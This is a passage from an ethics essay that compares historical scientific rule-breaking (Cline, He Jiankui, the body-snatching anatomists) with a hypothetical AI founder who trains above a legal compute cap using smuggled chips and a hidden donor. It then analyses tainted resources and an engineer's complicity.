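Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by giving patients a working gene. Federal rules on human subjects required him to get approval from a university review board, even for work abroad. The recombinant DNA guidelines also applied if he used molecules made with federal money.

Cline applied in May 1979. The review board and the university's biosafety committee each deferred to the other. Cline avoided the biosafety committee by promising to cut the DNA into fragments so that it no longer counted as recombinant, a change that arguably made the treatment riskier and less likely to work. He was also allowed to reject direct competitors as reviewers. The four outside experts who reviewed the plan all judged it premature.

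Cline treated two patients with beta thalassaemia, in which the body makes too little haemoglobin, before the UCLA board had decided on his plan. On 10 July 1980, at a hospital in Israel, he gave a 21-year-old woman 700 million of her own blood cells, which he had mixed with DNA carrying the gene. He had also irradiated her bone marrow to make room for the cells. Within a week he had treated a 16-year-old girl in Naples. The board rejected his plan the day after he finished.

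Cline used recombinant DNA in both patients after telling them and the Israeli hospital that he would not. This was technically the better choice, and he maintained that the difference was a detail he had not noticed at the time. Cook-Deegan, who relies mainly on a journalist's book about the case, says that Cline lied. A stronger version of the procedure had made the gene work only weakly and briefly in mice, and nobody had tried Cline's version in animals before he used it on the patients.

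Doctors in both countries took part without knowing everything. Rumours spread among blood researchers that summer. When a bioethicist at the NIH telephoned Cline to ask about them, he denied having done the experiment. The NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story. Israel's Health Ministry learned of the treatment from the newspaper, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Experiment in Genetic Engineering*. The ministry's acting head nevertheless defended Cline, saying he had been trying to cure a patient of a dangerous illness.

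The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that the university had asked Cline to step down temporarily as chief of haematology and oncology. He resigned the post, and the NIH ended several of his grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to every application for federal money and every proposal for work of this kind. He stayed in science, but his reputation never recovered.

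His breach helped bring closer supervision of the field. In 1984 the NIH committee on recombinant DNA set up a group to prepare for human gene therapy, and the group wrote more than a hundred questions that researchers had to answer before treating anyone. By the end of 1996 the committee had considered 149 proposed treatments, usually in public.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In 2003 the Chinese government issued guidelines that let scientists edit human embryos for research but not implant them in a woman. The guidelines also required an ethics committee to approve gene-editing projects, according to AsiaNews' *Convicted gene editor He Jiankui sentenced to three years*.

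He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the father had HIV. He edited their embryos to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. Two women became pregnant and three babies were born. According to China Daily, the court that tried him found that he knew he was breaking state regulations and had not verified that the method was safe or effective. He had forged the ethics approval. He had also fabricated information so that doctors unknowingly implanted the edited embryos, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

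Accounts differ on who paid for He Jiankui's project. Officials in Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that he had raised the money himself. He had earlier told a conference in Hong Kong that he covered the patients' costs, and that start-up funds from his university had paid for some of the gene sequencing. The university said it knew nothing about the project.

Some American scientists did know. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University has said that He told him of the plan early in 2018 and that he called it reckless. That April, He emailed Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, to say that a woman was pregnant. Mello objected and asked not to hear any more, but he stayed on as an adviser for months, according to emails that the Associated Press published. Neither man made the news public. (Whether they should have done so depends partly on the duty to report.)

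The project became public in November 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* found a description of it in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He then announced the birth of twins and, at the Hong Kong conference, revealed the second pregnancy. In December 2019 the court convicted him and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. *Times Higher Education* gives his sentence as three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, then about £327,000. Zhang Renli received two years in prison and a fine of one million yuan, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. According to *Chemistry World*, all three pleaded guilty, and the authorities banned them for life from working in or researching reproductive medicine.

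The court heard the case in private to protect the families, so outsiders know its findings mainly from state media summaries. China has since tightened the rule by amending its criminal law. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

### The anatomists

The anatomists are a better precedent for the founder. For centuries surgeons needed to dissect corpses to learn how to treat patients, but the law gave them very few. As a student in Louvain in 1536, Andreas Vesalius stole the skeleton of an executed criminal from the gallows outside the town. By his own account, he smuggled the bones in piece by piece and told people he had brought them from Paris. He later corrected many errors in the anatomy of Galen, an ancient physician who had worked largely from animals. For example, Vesalius showed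 that the human lower jaw is one bone, not two as Galen had taught.

In Britain the shortage became acute. From 1752 judges could send the bodies of hanged murderers to the surgeons, but by the 1820s students in London were dissecting several hundred bodies a year and executions supplied only a small fraction of them. Gangs dug up the rest. Digging up a corpse was an offence, though not theft, because nobody could own one. The medical schools bought the bodies and rarely asked where they came from, and magistrates often ignored the trade.

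The trade in stolen bodies was never secret in the way the founder's run is. In 1828 leading surgeons gave evidence to a parliamentary committee, and Sir Astley Cooper told it that he could obtain anyone's body for dissection, whatever the person's station in life. The penalties fell mostly on the gangs that supplied the bodies.

The trade in corpses also created a motive for murder. In Edinburgh in 1828, William Burke and William Hare killed 16 people and sold the bodies to an anatomy lecturer, Robert Knox. Burke was hanged, but nobody prosecuted Knox, who said he had known nothing. After a similar murder in London, Parliament passed the Anatomy Act of 1832, which licensed anatomists, appointed inspectors and let the people in charge of a body hand it over for dissection if no relative objected. Most of these bodies came from workhouses, so the risk of being dissected, once shared by everyone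 who was buried, now fell mostly on the poor.

### Benefits that lawful work would not soon have brought

The anatomists pass this test better than the biologists. A surgeon operating without anaesthetic had to finish within minutes, and patients were much safer with one who had practised on dead bodies. A student who obeyed the law would have had little chance to practise in Britain. Those who could afford it had a lawful alternative in Paris, where hospitals supplied the schools with unclaimed bodies, and many British students went there to practise.

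The San Francisco researchers gained about three months because Ullrich did not wait for pMB9. That mattered a great deal in the race for a patent, but people with diabetes hardly benefited, since the rat gene was not a medicine. In 1978, Genentech and another Californian laboratory produced the first human insulin made by bacteria, using a gene they had built chemically instead of copying it from an animal.

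Cline's patients gained nothing from his treatment, according to the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy's *Timeline of Gene and Cell Therapy*. Cook-Deegan points out that doctors were already testing a better one, blood transfusions combined with drugs that remove excess iron. Both patients later received it and lived for more than a decade. This weakens Cline's best defence, the Israeli official's argument that a doctor may try an unproven treatment on someone who is dying. American regulators did not approve a gene therapy for beta thalassaemia until 2022, so Cline was not merely a few months ahead of approval by a slow committee.

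The couples in He Jiankui's experiment could have had healthy children without gene editing. Clinics could already separate sperm from the fluid that carries HIV, which greatly reduces the chance that a father will pass on the virus.

The founder's run most resembles the San Francisco case because it would mainly gain time, a little over eight months if training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. For that gain to count as much as the anatomists' did, the founder would have to say who would be worse off if the work waited that long, as a surgeon in 1820 could have done by pointing to the next patient.

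### What a rule's later relaxation proves

When the authorities relax a rule, the person who broke it may claim to have been right. The San Francisco case is the best support for this claim. Six months after Ullrich started, the NIH permitted exactly what he had done. pBR322 was also safer than pMB9, the plasmid he was supposed to use in the meantime, so for more than eleven weeks the guidelines steered researchers towards the less safe plasmid.

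But Ullrich and his colleagues did not have the Seattle results in February. The plasmid's designers had good reasons to expect that it would be safe, because they thought it less likely to pass from one bacterium to another, and they were right. Suppose such predictions are right nine times in ten, and ten laboratories each use a different plasmid before anyone has tested it. On average nine of them will see the NIH permit what they did, and will feel vindicated. The chance that at least one of the ten plasmids is dangerous is still

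1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Each laboratory's later vindication is therefore weak evidence that its people were right to go ahead, because it depends on a test that other people carried out while obeying the rule. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has not shown that the junction needs no light, even if the council later removes the light because traffic has fallen.

The later relaxation of a rule is better evidence when the facts that justified it were already available at the time of the breach and the authorities ignored them. The anatomists' case is closer to this. Surgeons had known for generations everything Parliament learned about the human body between 1828 and 1832, and Parliament could have provided bodies much earlier. The Anatomy Act supports the anatomists' complaint that the old law was unreasonable, but it does not show that they were right to buy bodies without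 asking where they came from. The murders are a strong reason to think they were wrong.

Data from another university, not a hidden breach at UCSF, got pBR322 certified. In the biological cases where a breach did influence the rules, the authorities supervised the work more closely or punished it more severely. Cook-Deegan thinks most scientists obeyed the recombinant DNA guidelines partly because the guidelines adapted to new evidence, and that more would have broken them if they had been more burdensome or scientifically suspect. This supports a cap on AI training that officials must review regularly. A founder who expects officials to raise the cap could help by giving them evidence, as the Seattle laboratory did.

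If legislators raise the limit in 2028, the founder will probably say that the run was harmless, and that may be true. But legislators might raise it because methods for testing dangerous models have improved, which would mean the founder trained one before anybody knew how to test it.

### Secrecy and the repair of harm

Journalists made all three biological breaches public, some of whom were following rumours that colleagues had already heard. The breaches varied greatly in how much anyone could still put right.

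| Case | Time hidden from the public | What was still possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Nearly eight months after the researchers knew | The laboratory could have destroyed everything it had made |
| Cline | About three months | Doctors could watch the patients, but not undo the treatment |
| He | At least seven months after the first pregnancy | Doctors can watch the children, who may pass on the changes |

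Cline's Israeli patient was hospitalized with a dangerously irregular heartbeat soon after her treatment. Excess iron from her disease was the more likely cause, but nobody could rule out the experimental treatment because no one had tested it. A doctor who did not know what Cline had put into her blood would have been even less able to judge the cause. Cline never fully reported his results, so other researchers could not learn much from them.

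Secrecy did more harm in He's case. If he had published his plan before implanting any embryo, other scientists could have told him that his edits might not copy the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. When *MIT Technology Review* published parts of his manuscript a year after the births, geneticists could see that the edits had not copied it. The children will live with changes that nobody had studied in a human before.

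At UCSF the secrecy hurt no patient, but it kept relevant facts from Congress. In the spring of 1977 legislators were debating whether to pass stricter laws on recombinant DNA research, and scientists were assuring them that the guidelines worked. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach could have wrecked the NIH's strategy at that moment and led to a rigid statute, which he thinks would have been a serious mistake. A defender of the founder could cite this as a case where concealment protected good science from frightened politicians.

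The evidence for that is thin, because the senators found out in November and Congress still passed no law. Cook-Deegan suggests that admitting an honest mistake early and openly might have strengthened trust in the guidelines. The cover-up made the affair damaging, and 18 years later the researchers were still explaining their letters to a judge.

People who worked on these projects without knowing the truth were also at risk. The doctors who implanted He's embryos could not have refused because they did not know they had a reason to, and Mara was in the same position until day 60. Zhang and Qin knew, and the court punished them for their own part in the work.

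## Unlawfully obtained money, chips and data

Mara's founder exceeded the cap on training runs, but also used a front company to buy the chips and is hiding the donor who paid for them. If the founder had planned a run of only 50 days, it would have used about 8.75 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the cap, so the research itself would have been lawful. Others might still have had good reason to object to how the founder paid for it.

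People often call such resources tainted, but the word covers at least four different wrongs:

- injuring the person from whom someone took the resource
- rewarding a criminal with money, influence or a better reputation
- deceiving a supplier or donor
- defeating a safeguard that protects the public

The differences affect what the holder of a resource should do with it. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas asks whether people may give ill-gotten gains as alms. A thief may not, because the money still belongs to its owner. If giving and receiving the money were both wrong, as when someone buys a church office, the receiver should give it to the poor rather than keep or return it. If the work was wrong but the payment wasn't, the earner may keep the money or give it away. Aquinas's example is prostitution, and many readers will disagree with him about that. But he was right to ask whether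 anyone else has a claim to the money.

On this view, a stolen chip does not taint everything people compute with it. If a lawful project on stolen chips found a cure for a disease, doctors should use the cure, since forgetting it would not help the chips' owner. But the owner could still demand the chips back, along with payment for their use.

### The chip prosecutions

The United States requires a licence to export its advanced AI chips to China, because they could strengthen China's armed forces. A smuggler can therefore do wrong even if everyone in the chain of sale gets paid.

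In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, in March 2026. They are Wally Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board, Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of these servers went to China without a licence within a few weeks in spring 2025. Each defendant faced up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate export controls, and up to five years each for conspiring to smuggle and conspiring to defraud the United States.

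Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reported that Liaw's trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027, while EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published in December, gives 3 May as his court date. Chang is a fugitive. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

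In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reported that prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing set for February 2026, and his company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who could receive 20 years, and Fanyue Gong, who could receive ten. Both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

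In November 2025 prosecutors brought similar charges against four people in Florida. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) gives the maximum sentences as 20 years for each export-control or money-laundering count and ten for each smuggling count. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, over more than $300 million of servers. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) lists one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money.

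Judges can impose much less than the maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

### What a person must know

To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, prosecutors must show that she acted wilfully. Broadly, this means she knew her conduct was unlawful, though she need not have known which regulation she was breaking. The charge against two people arrested in California in August 2025 therefore included the words "knowingly and willfully", as Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reported.

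Evidence of what defendants knew is therefore very important. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, according to Covering Katy News. In a Georgia case from March 2026, prosecutors cite text messages that they say show three defendants knew the chips were meant for China. Neither order in that case went through, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, but people can be guilty of conspiracy even if their plan fails.

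The rules reach further than the criminal statute. The Commerce Department can impose civil fines on people who did not know they were breaking the law. Its regulations also forbid anyone to use, store or service a controlled item while knowing that someone exported it unlawfully. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so an engineer can't protect herself by taking care not to ask. If she innocently installs smuggled chips and learns the truth two months later, she may start breaking the rules simply by keeping them running. (Whether she is also guilty of aiding and abetting the smuggler is a separate matter.)

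### Who is wronged when a smuggler pays full price

Super Micro's chief executive told investors that the company was a victim. Taiwanese prosecutors take a similar view in a related case. In August 2026 they charged eight people, including managers at the local branches of Nvidia and Super Micro, with forgery and breach of trust. They say the defendants damaged the two companies' interests and reputations, according to UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*.

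This is wrong, but less serious than theft. The supplier receives its asking price, but loses control over whom it deals with and may face investigations, lawsuits and fines. A supplier may also be less innocent than it claims. Super Micro's board announced in August that its inquiry had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, and that the company had dismissed some employees. But Gerut points out that a 2024 inquiry also found no attempt to evade export controls, although prosecutors say the smuggling was already under way by then.

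The public has a different complaint, which the supplier can't waive. Even if Super Micro forgave everyone involved, the chips would still be in China and the government wouldn't know what people were doing with them. Smuggling also gives officials a reason to tighten the rules for honest buyers. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department said in November that companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences for advanced chips unless they were headquartered in the United States.

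A defendant can argue that the safeguard never mattered much. The Wire China noted that on the day the Justice Department revealed the Texas case, the government announced it would allow sales to China of a chip that made up much of Hsu's trade. The judge in Houston at first ordered prosecutors to hand over White House records about the policy change. He withdrew the order in June 2026 and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

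The change of policy weakens the claim that every smuggled chip was a grave threat. But the government agreed to sales to customers it had vetted, and a smuggler's customers have avoided that vetting. The later permission is therefore weak evidence in the smugglers' favour, as later permission was for the UCSF researchers.

### FTX's money

Cases involving money show more clearly when someone must return a resource. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research invested $500 million in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, also committed about $160 million in grants, some of them for AI safety. FTX collapsed that November because Alameda had spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded both companies, of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him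 to 25 years in prison.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic or the grant recipients knew about the fraud, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he had seen enough red flags about Bankman-Fried to give him only non-voting shares and keep him off the board. *Time* reported in 2023 that several leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, had heard warnings about his conduct years earlier. The warnings concerned his honesty and management, not theft from customers. A recipient who hears that a donor is dishonest should ask where the money comes from, but she can't be expected to uncover a fraud that also fooled professional investors.

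Anthropic did not have to repay the $500 million, because it had given shares in return. The administrators of the bankrupt companies sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to help repay creditors. Most customers were due to recover at least the dollar value their accounts had in November 2022, although cryptocurrency prices had since risen steeply.

The grant recipients were in a weaker position because they had given nothing in exchange for the money, and American bankruptcy law often lets administrators recover recent gifts of this kind, even from an innocent charity. Effective Ventures, which ran several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, roughly everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, said it would return a $1.25 million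 grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required.

The profit on the Anthropic shares does not excuse the theft, because customers carried the risk of an investment they never chose. When Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that customers would get their money back, Judge Lewis Kaplan replied that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins is not entitled to a lighter sentence.

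### Epstein's money

Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are harder to classify. Epstein, a financier, pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution, including from a minor. Nobody showed that he had taken the money he gave MIT from the girls he abused, so it did not obviously belong to them. The main objection was that MIT's scientists were rewarding him.

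The law firm Goodwin Procter, which MIT hired to investigate, reported in January 2020 that Jeffrey Epstein had made ten gifts to MIT between 2002 and 2017, totalling $850,000. Nine came after his conviction, and $525,000 went to the Media Lab. By 2013, three MIT vice-presidents had learned of his gifts and his conviction. They let the lab accept more on the understanding that the gifts would be small and anonymous. MIT had no policy against accepting money from such a donor, but the investigators called the decision a serious error of judgement. Joi Ito, the lab's director, had already resigned in September 2019.

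Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and friend of Ito's, argued in an online essay that year that a university which takes a criminal's money should at least take it anonymously, so that he can't use the gift to repair his reputation. This is a reasonable defence of anonymity, but Lessig still concluded that MIT should have refused the gifts, because they were likely to become public eventually and would then cause great pain to people who had suffered abuse.

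Anonymity also did not keep Epstein from benefiting from his gifts. He visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017 and met well-known scientists there. Because few people at MIT knew where the money came from, few could object. MIT's president promised that MIT would donate an amount equal to Epstein's gifts to charities for survivors of sexual abuse. That was better than returning the money to Epstein's estate for the sake of appearances, although a payment made after a scandal is little evidence of what MIT would have done without the scandal.

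### Pirated books and stolen secrets

Some staff at Meta, which makes the Llama models, had doubts about using pirated books, even though copying data leaves the owner with the original. Court records from a lawsuit against the company show that they discussed LibGen, an online library of pirated books, in 2022 and 2023. One engineer wrote that "torrenting [downloading files from other users] from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". A researcher said she needed to draw a line at pirated material. According to an internal memo, the team received approval to use LibGen after the question was escalated to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg.

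In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the claim that it had infringed copyright by training on the books. He stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their work, and that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general. He did not rule on their claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

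In a case against Anthropic that same week, Judge William Alsup ruled on the training of Claude separately from how the company had obtained the books. He held that training on books was fair use, an exception to American copyright law, and that Anthropic had lawfully scanned the millions of printed books it bought. But Anthropic had first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and he found that it had no right to keep those in a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay the authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

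Anthropic could therefore have done much the same research lawfully by paying for the books. Alsup also observed that buying a copy later would not excuse Anthropic for stealing it, though it might reduce the damages. The authors lost the price of a copy and their say over who could have one, losses that were individually small but very numerous.

Data can also be valuable because other people don't have it. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage for taking confidential documents about AI chips. Google lost exclusive access to its secrets even though it still had all the documents.

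Returning data is often impossible, since a model keeps what it has learned after its makers delete the files. American regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the model as well. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, destroy facial-recognition systems it had built with its users' pictures. The commission said Everalbum had misled users about how it used facial recognition. Anthropic's settlement did not require it to destroy any models. Deletion makes most sense when the model keeps harming the people whose data it contains, for example by identifying their faces, or when payment would not stop companies from doing it again.

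### Give it back or use it well

The dispute over tainted gifts goes back at least to 1905, when Washington Gladden, a minister in Ohio, objected to a Congregational missionary board's acceptance of $100,000 from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. Gladden thought Rockefeller's company had grown rich by unfairly crushing its competitors, and that a church that took a share of the money would find it hard to say so. George Bernard Shaw took the other side in *Major Barbara*, a play first performed that year, in which the Salvation Army accepts money from a distiller and an arms manufacturer. In the preface, Shaw argued that practically all spare money is bound up with vice and exploitation, so a charity that insisted on clean money would have none.

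Shaw's argument that all money is dirty is persuasive when the complaint is that a donor's business does general harm. If a laboratory refuses the money, the donor keeps it and may well spend it on something worse. But the argument doesn't work when the money belongs to an identifiable person, such as an FTX customer who wants her savings back.

An AI safety group might reply that its research could help save millions of lives, whereas the customer would only get back money she had gambled on cryptocurrency. That estimate may be correct, but Bankman-Fried could have made it before he took the money. If it justifies keeping stolen savings, it is hard to see why it would not also have justified stealing them.

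The case for keeping money is much better when no victim can be found, or when a refund would go to the wrongdoer. Returning a gift to a fraudster who has spent his victims' money elsewhere gives him more to spend. The recipient can give the money to people the donor harmed or to a related charity, or use it for the research if nobody has a stronger claim. She should not praise the donor or give him influence over the work. If she makes it known that her laboratory will keep whatever it is given, other fraudsters could donate to it to look respectable.

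### Finding out later

Someone who accepts a resource after making reasonable inquiries does nothing wrong by accepting it. If she later learns that it was obtained unlawfully, her obligations depend on what she still has.

A partner in an English firm of solicitors stole from its client account and gambled the money away at the Playboy Club in London, which knew nothing about the theft. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), the House of Lords ordered the club to repay the firm about £151,000, after deducting the winnings the club had paid to the thief. The judges accepted that an innocent recipient who has changed their position in good faith should not always have to return the full amount.

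The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that has spent half of a stolen grant on salaries before anyone discovers the theft. It should stop spending at once, keep the remaining half safe and offer it to the victims. For the spent half, it might repay what it can afford without ruining people who did honest work for their wages. A rich company has much less excuse for not repaying it all. If the laboratory spends the rest after it learns of the theft, it can no longer claim good faith.

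Smuggled chips require a different response, because returning them to the smuggler would put them back on the market. Whoever has them should stop using them and ask the authorities, through a lawyer if necessary, what to do with them.

People will disagree about when somebody has learned enough. One of the defendants in Taiwan managed space in the data centre where the servers stood. According to UDN, he denied guilt at a November hearing, saying he was like a landlord and the client had told him the servers were going to Japan. He says he began to suspect otherwise only after the Lunar New Year, when he heard someone mention the price of a server in mainland China. The court has not decided whether to believe him. If he is telling the truth, his earlier help was innocent, but once he became suspicious, he had a reason to ask questions before helping further.

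### The founder's chips, donor and data

The four wrongs apply unevenly to Mara's founder:

| Wrong | In this case | What would help to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Injuring an owner | The supplier received its price, but the donor's money may be stolen | Find out where the money came from, and sell the chips for the victims if it was stolen |
| Rewarding a criminal | The people behind the front company may have profited, and the donor may expect access to the model | Pay them nothing more and give the donor no access |
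| Deceiving a supplier or donor | The supplier did not know the real buyer, and the donor may think the run has a licence | Tell them both the truth |
| Defeating a safeguard | The hidden purchase made it easier to conceal a run above the cap | Stop the run and tell the regulator |

If the run had stayed within the cap, the founder would still owe the supplier an explanation and might still be holding stolen money, but could put both right without giving up the research. The supplier might agree to the sale after the fact. But because the run is over the cap, it would be unlawful even if the supplier and donor agreed to it, or if the donor were honest and the founder had bought the $16 million of chips openly. The illicit resources make the founder's conduct worse mainly because they add victims and make the run harder for the regulator to find.

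The donor matters most, because so much about the donor is unknown. If the donor made the money honestly and believed the founder's story, the founder has wronged the donor too. If the donor knew about the plan, the donor helped carry it out. If the donor stole the money, the people it was stolen from have a claim to the chips, much as FTX's customers had a claim to the Anthropic shares. They would want the chips sold quickly, since AI chips lose value as better ones appear.

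Mara holds none of these resources except her wages. She earned her wages up to day 60 honestly, so she doesn't have to give them back. That would not be true of wages for keeping the run going after day 60. Because she built the data pipeline, she is also better placed than anyone else to find out whether the company had a right to the training text. If the text includes pirated books, her work brought them in.

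## How far an engineer shares in the wrong

For 60 days Mara supplied text to an unlawful training run that she thought was licensed. If she keeps her pipeline working after that, she will be knowingly helping the founder break the law. The founder would be the principal, the person who commits the main wrong, and Mara would be an accomplice. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether an accomplice has to make any difference to what the principal does. This matters in a company where almost any employee could say that the run would have gone ahead without them.

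### Taking part and making a difference

According to the philosopher Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). Suppose 20 engineers work on a run that any 19 of them could finish. A rule that blamed only people who made a difference might blame none of them, because each could truthfully say that she wasn't needed.

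Kutz compares joint action to a picnic. One friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese, each for the sake of the picnic, and afterwards both can say "we did it". He applies the same idea to an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer is complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he dislikes its aims. Mara's pipeline could also serve a lawful run, but she has known since day 60 that it serves an unlawful one.

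Mara might reply that she only handles the data. Kutz discusses a similar excuse from Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory works on probable weapons technology for the US Defense Department. He thinks she can't sincerely keep claiming that she only works in the lab, because what she does there makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that some people deceive themselves well enough to keep up such a claim easily. She would ask instead whether a person's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation she works for. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration-camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings while the SS was murdering millions. He may have believed that he was upholding the law, but that was not a coherent description of his job in such an organisation.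 Mara's company is nothing like the SS, but it is still useful to ask whether the pipeline has any purpose other than training this model.

In *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that there is no complicity without a causal contribution. He thinks accomplices make a difference through the principal, the person who commits the wrong. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death by getting the hitman to kill, though only the hitman is the killer.

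The difference someone makes is harder to see when she lends tools to a burglar who would have got in without them. Gardner answers that the lender has added a burglary she helped with and removed one she had no part in. She can't treat these as cancelling out, because she has to answer for her own contributions in a way she doesn't for other people's. If her help has no effect at all on the burglar, Gardner calls it a failed attempt to assist, which may be wrong but is not complicity.

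Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that many differences are irrelevant. If someone gives a murderer a red shirt to replace his green one, the murder is different, but the shirt does not help bring it about. He also discusses *Larkin v. Police*, a 1987 New Zealand case. Larkin overheard men planning to burgle a liquor store and decided, without telling them, to keep watch outside. He arrived too late, so the court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice even if the burglars had never needed his warning. Lookouts often help burglars, which is a good reason for a rule against keeping watch for them, but on Kutz's view nobody has to prove that a particular lookout made a difference.

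The disagreement between Kutz and Gardner would matter for a standby engineer at Mara's company who knows the truth and keeps ready a spare pipeline that nobody uses. Kutz would call him complicit, but Gardner would not unless having a spare made the founder more willing to go on. The disagreement matters much less for Mara, because the model is learning from text that her pipeline delivers.

Mara may object that she never wanted the run to succeed once she knew about it. Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) distinguishes people who assist a wrong without meaning to promote it from people who act jointly. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle to anyone who *knowingly* participates, whether or not they succeed in contributing. That seems right for an employee, because an engineer who disapproves of the run and maintains it anyway gives the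 founder the same help as one who approves.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin are more interested in how complicit a person is. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to somebody else's wrong. Because potential contributions count, the definition covers the standby engineer. It excludes people who carry out the wrong together, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility.

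Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, set out minimum conditions for sharing in a wrong. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. The contributor must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, that she is contributing and what is wrong with what she contributes to. She need not share the main wrongdoer's aims.

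Above that minimum, blame varies. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives this formula from their 2013 book:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on how freely she acted and what she knew. B is the badness of the main wrong, and C is the size of her contribution, including how central it was, how close it was to the wrong and how easily she could reverse it. S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal, but her R is zero, so her blame is zero. If a contributor doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose at all, S is zero, but the first product can still be large.

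Nobody can measure these quantities. B is also missing from the second product, so taken literally, that part of the blame would be the same for sharing the purpose of a trivial wrong as for sharing the purpose of a terrible one. But the formula is still a useful list of what to ask about three people at the company: the procurement manager, a cleaner and Mara. Suppose the procurement manager set up the front company knowing that the run had no licence, while the cleaner empties the office bins at night.

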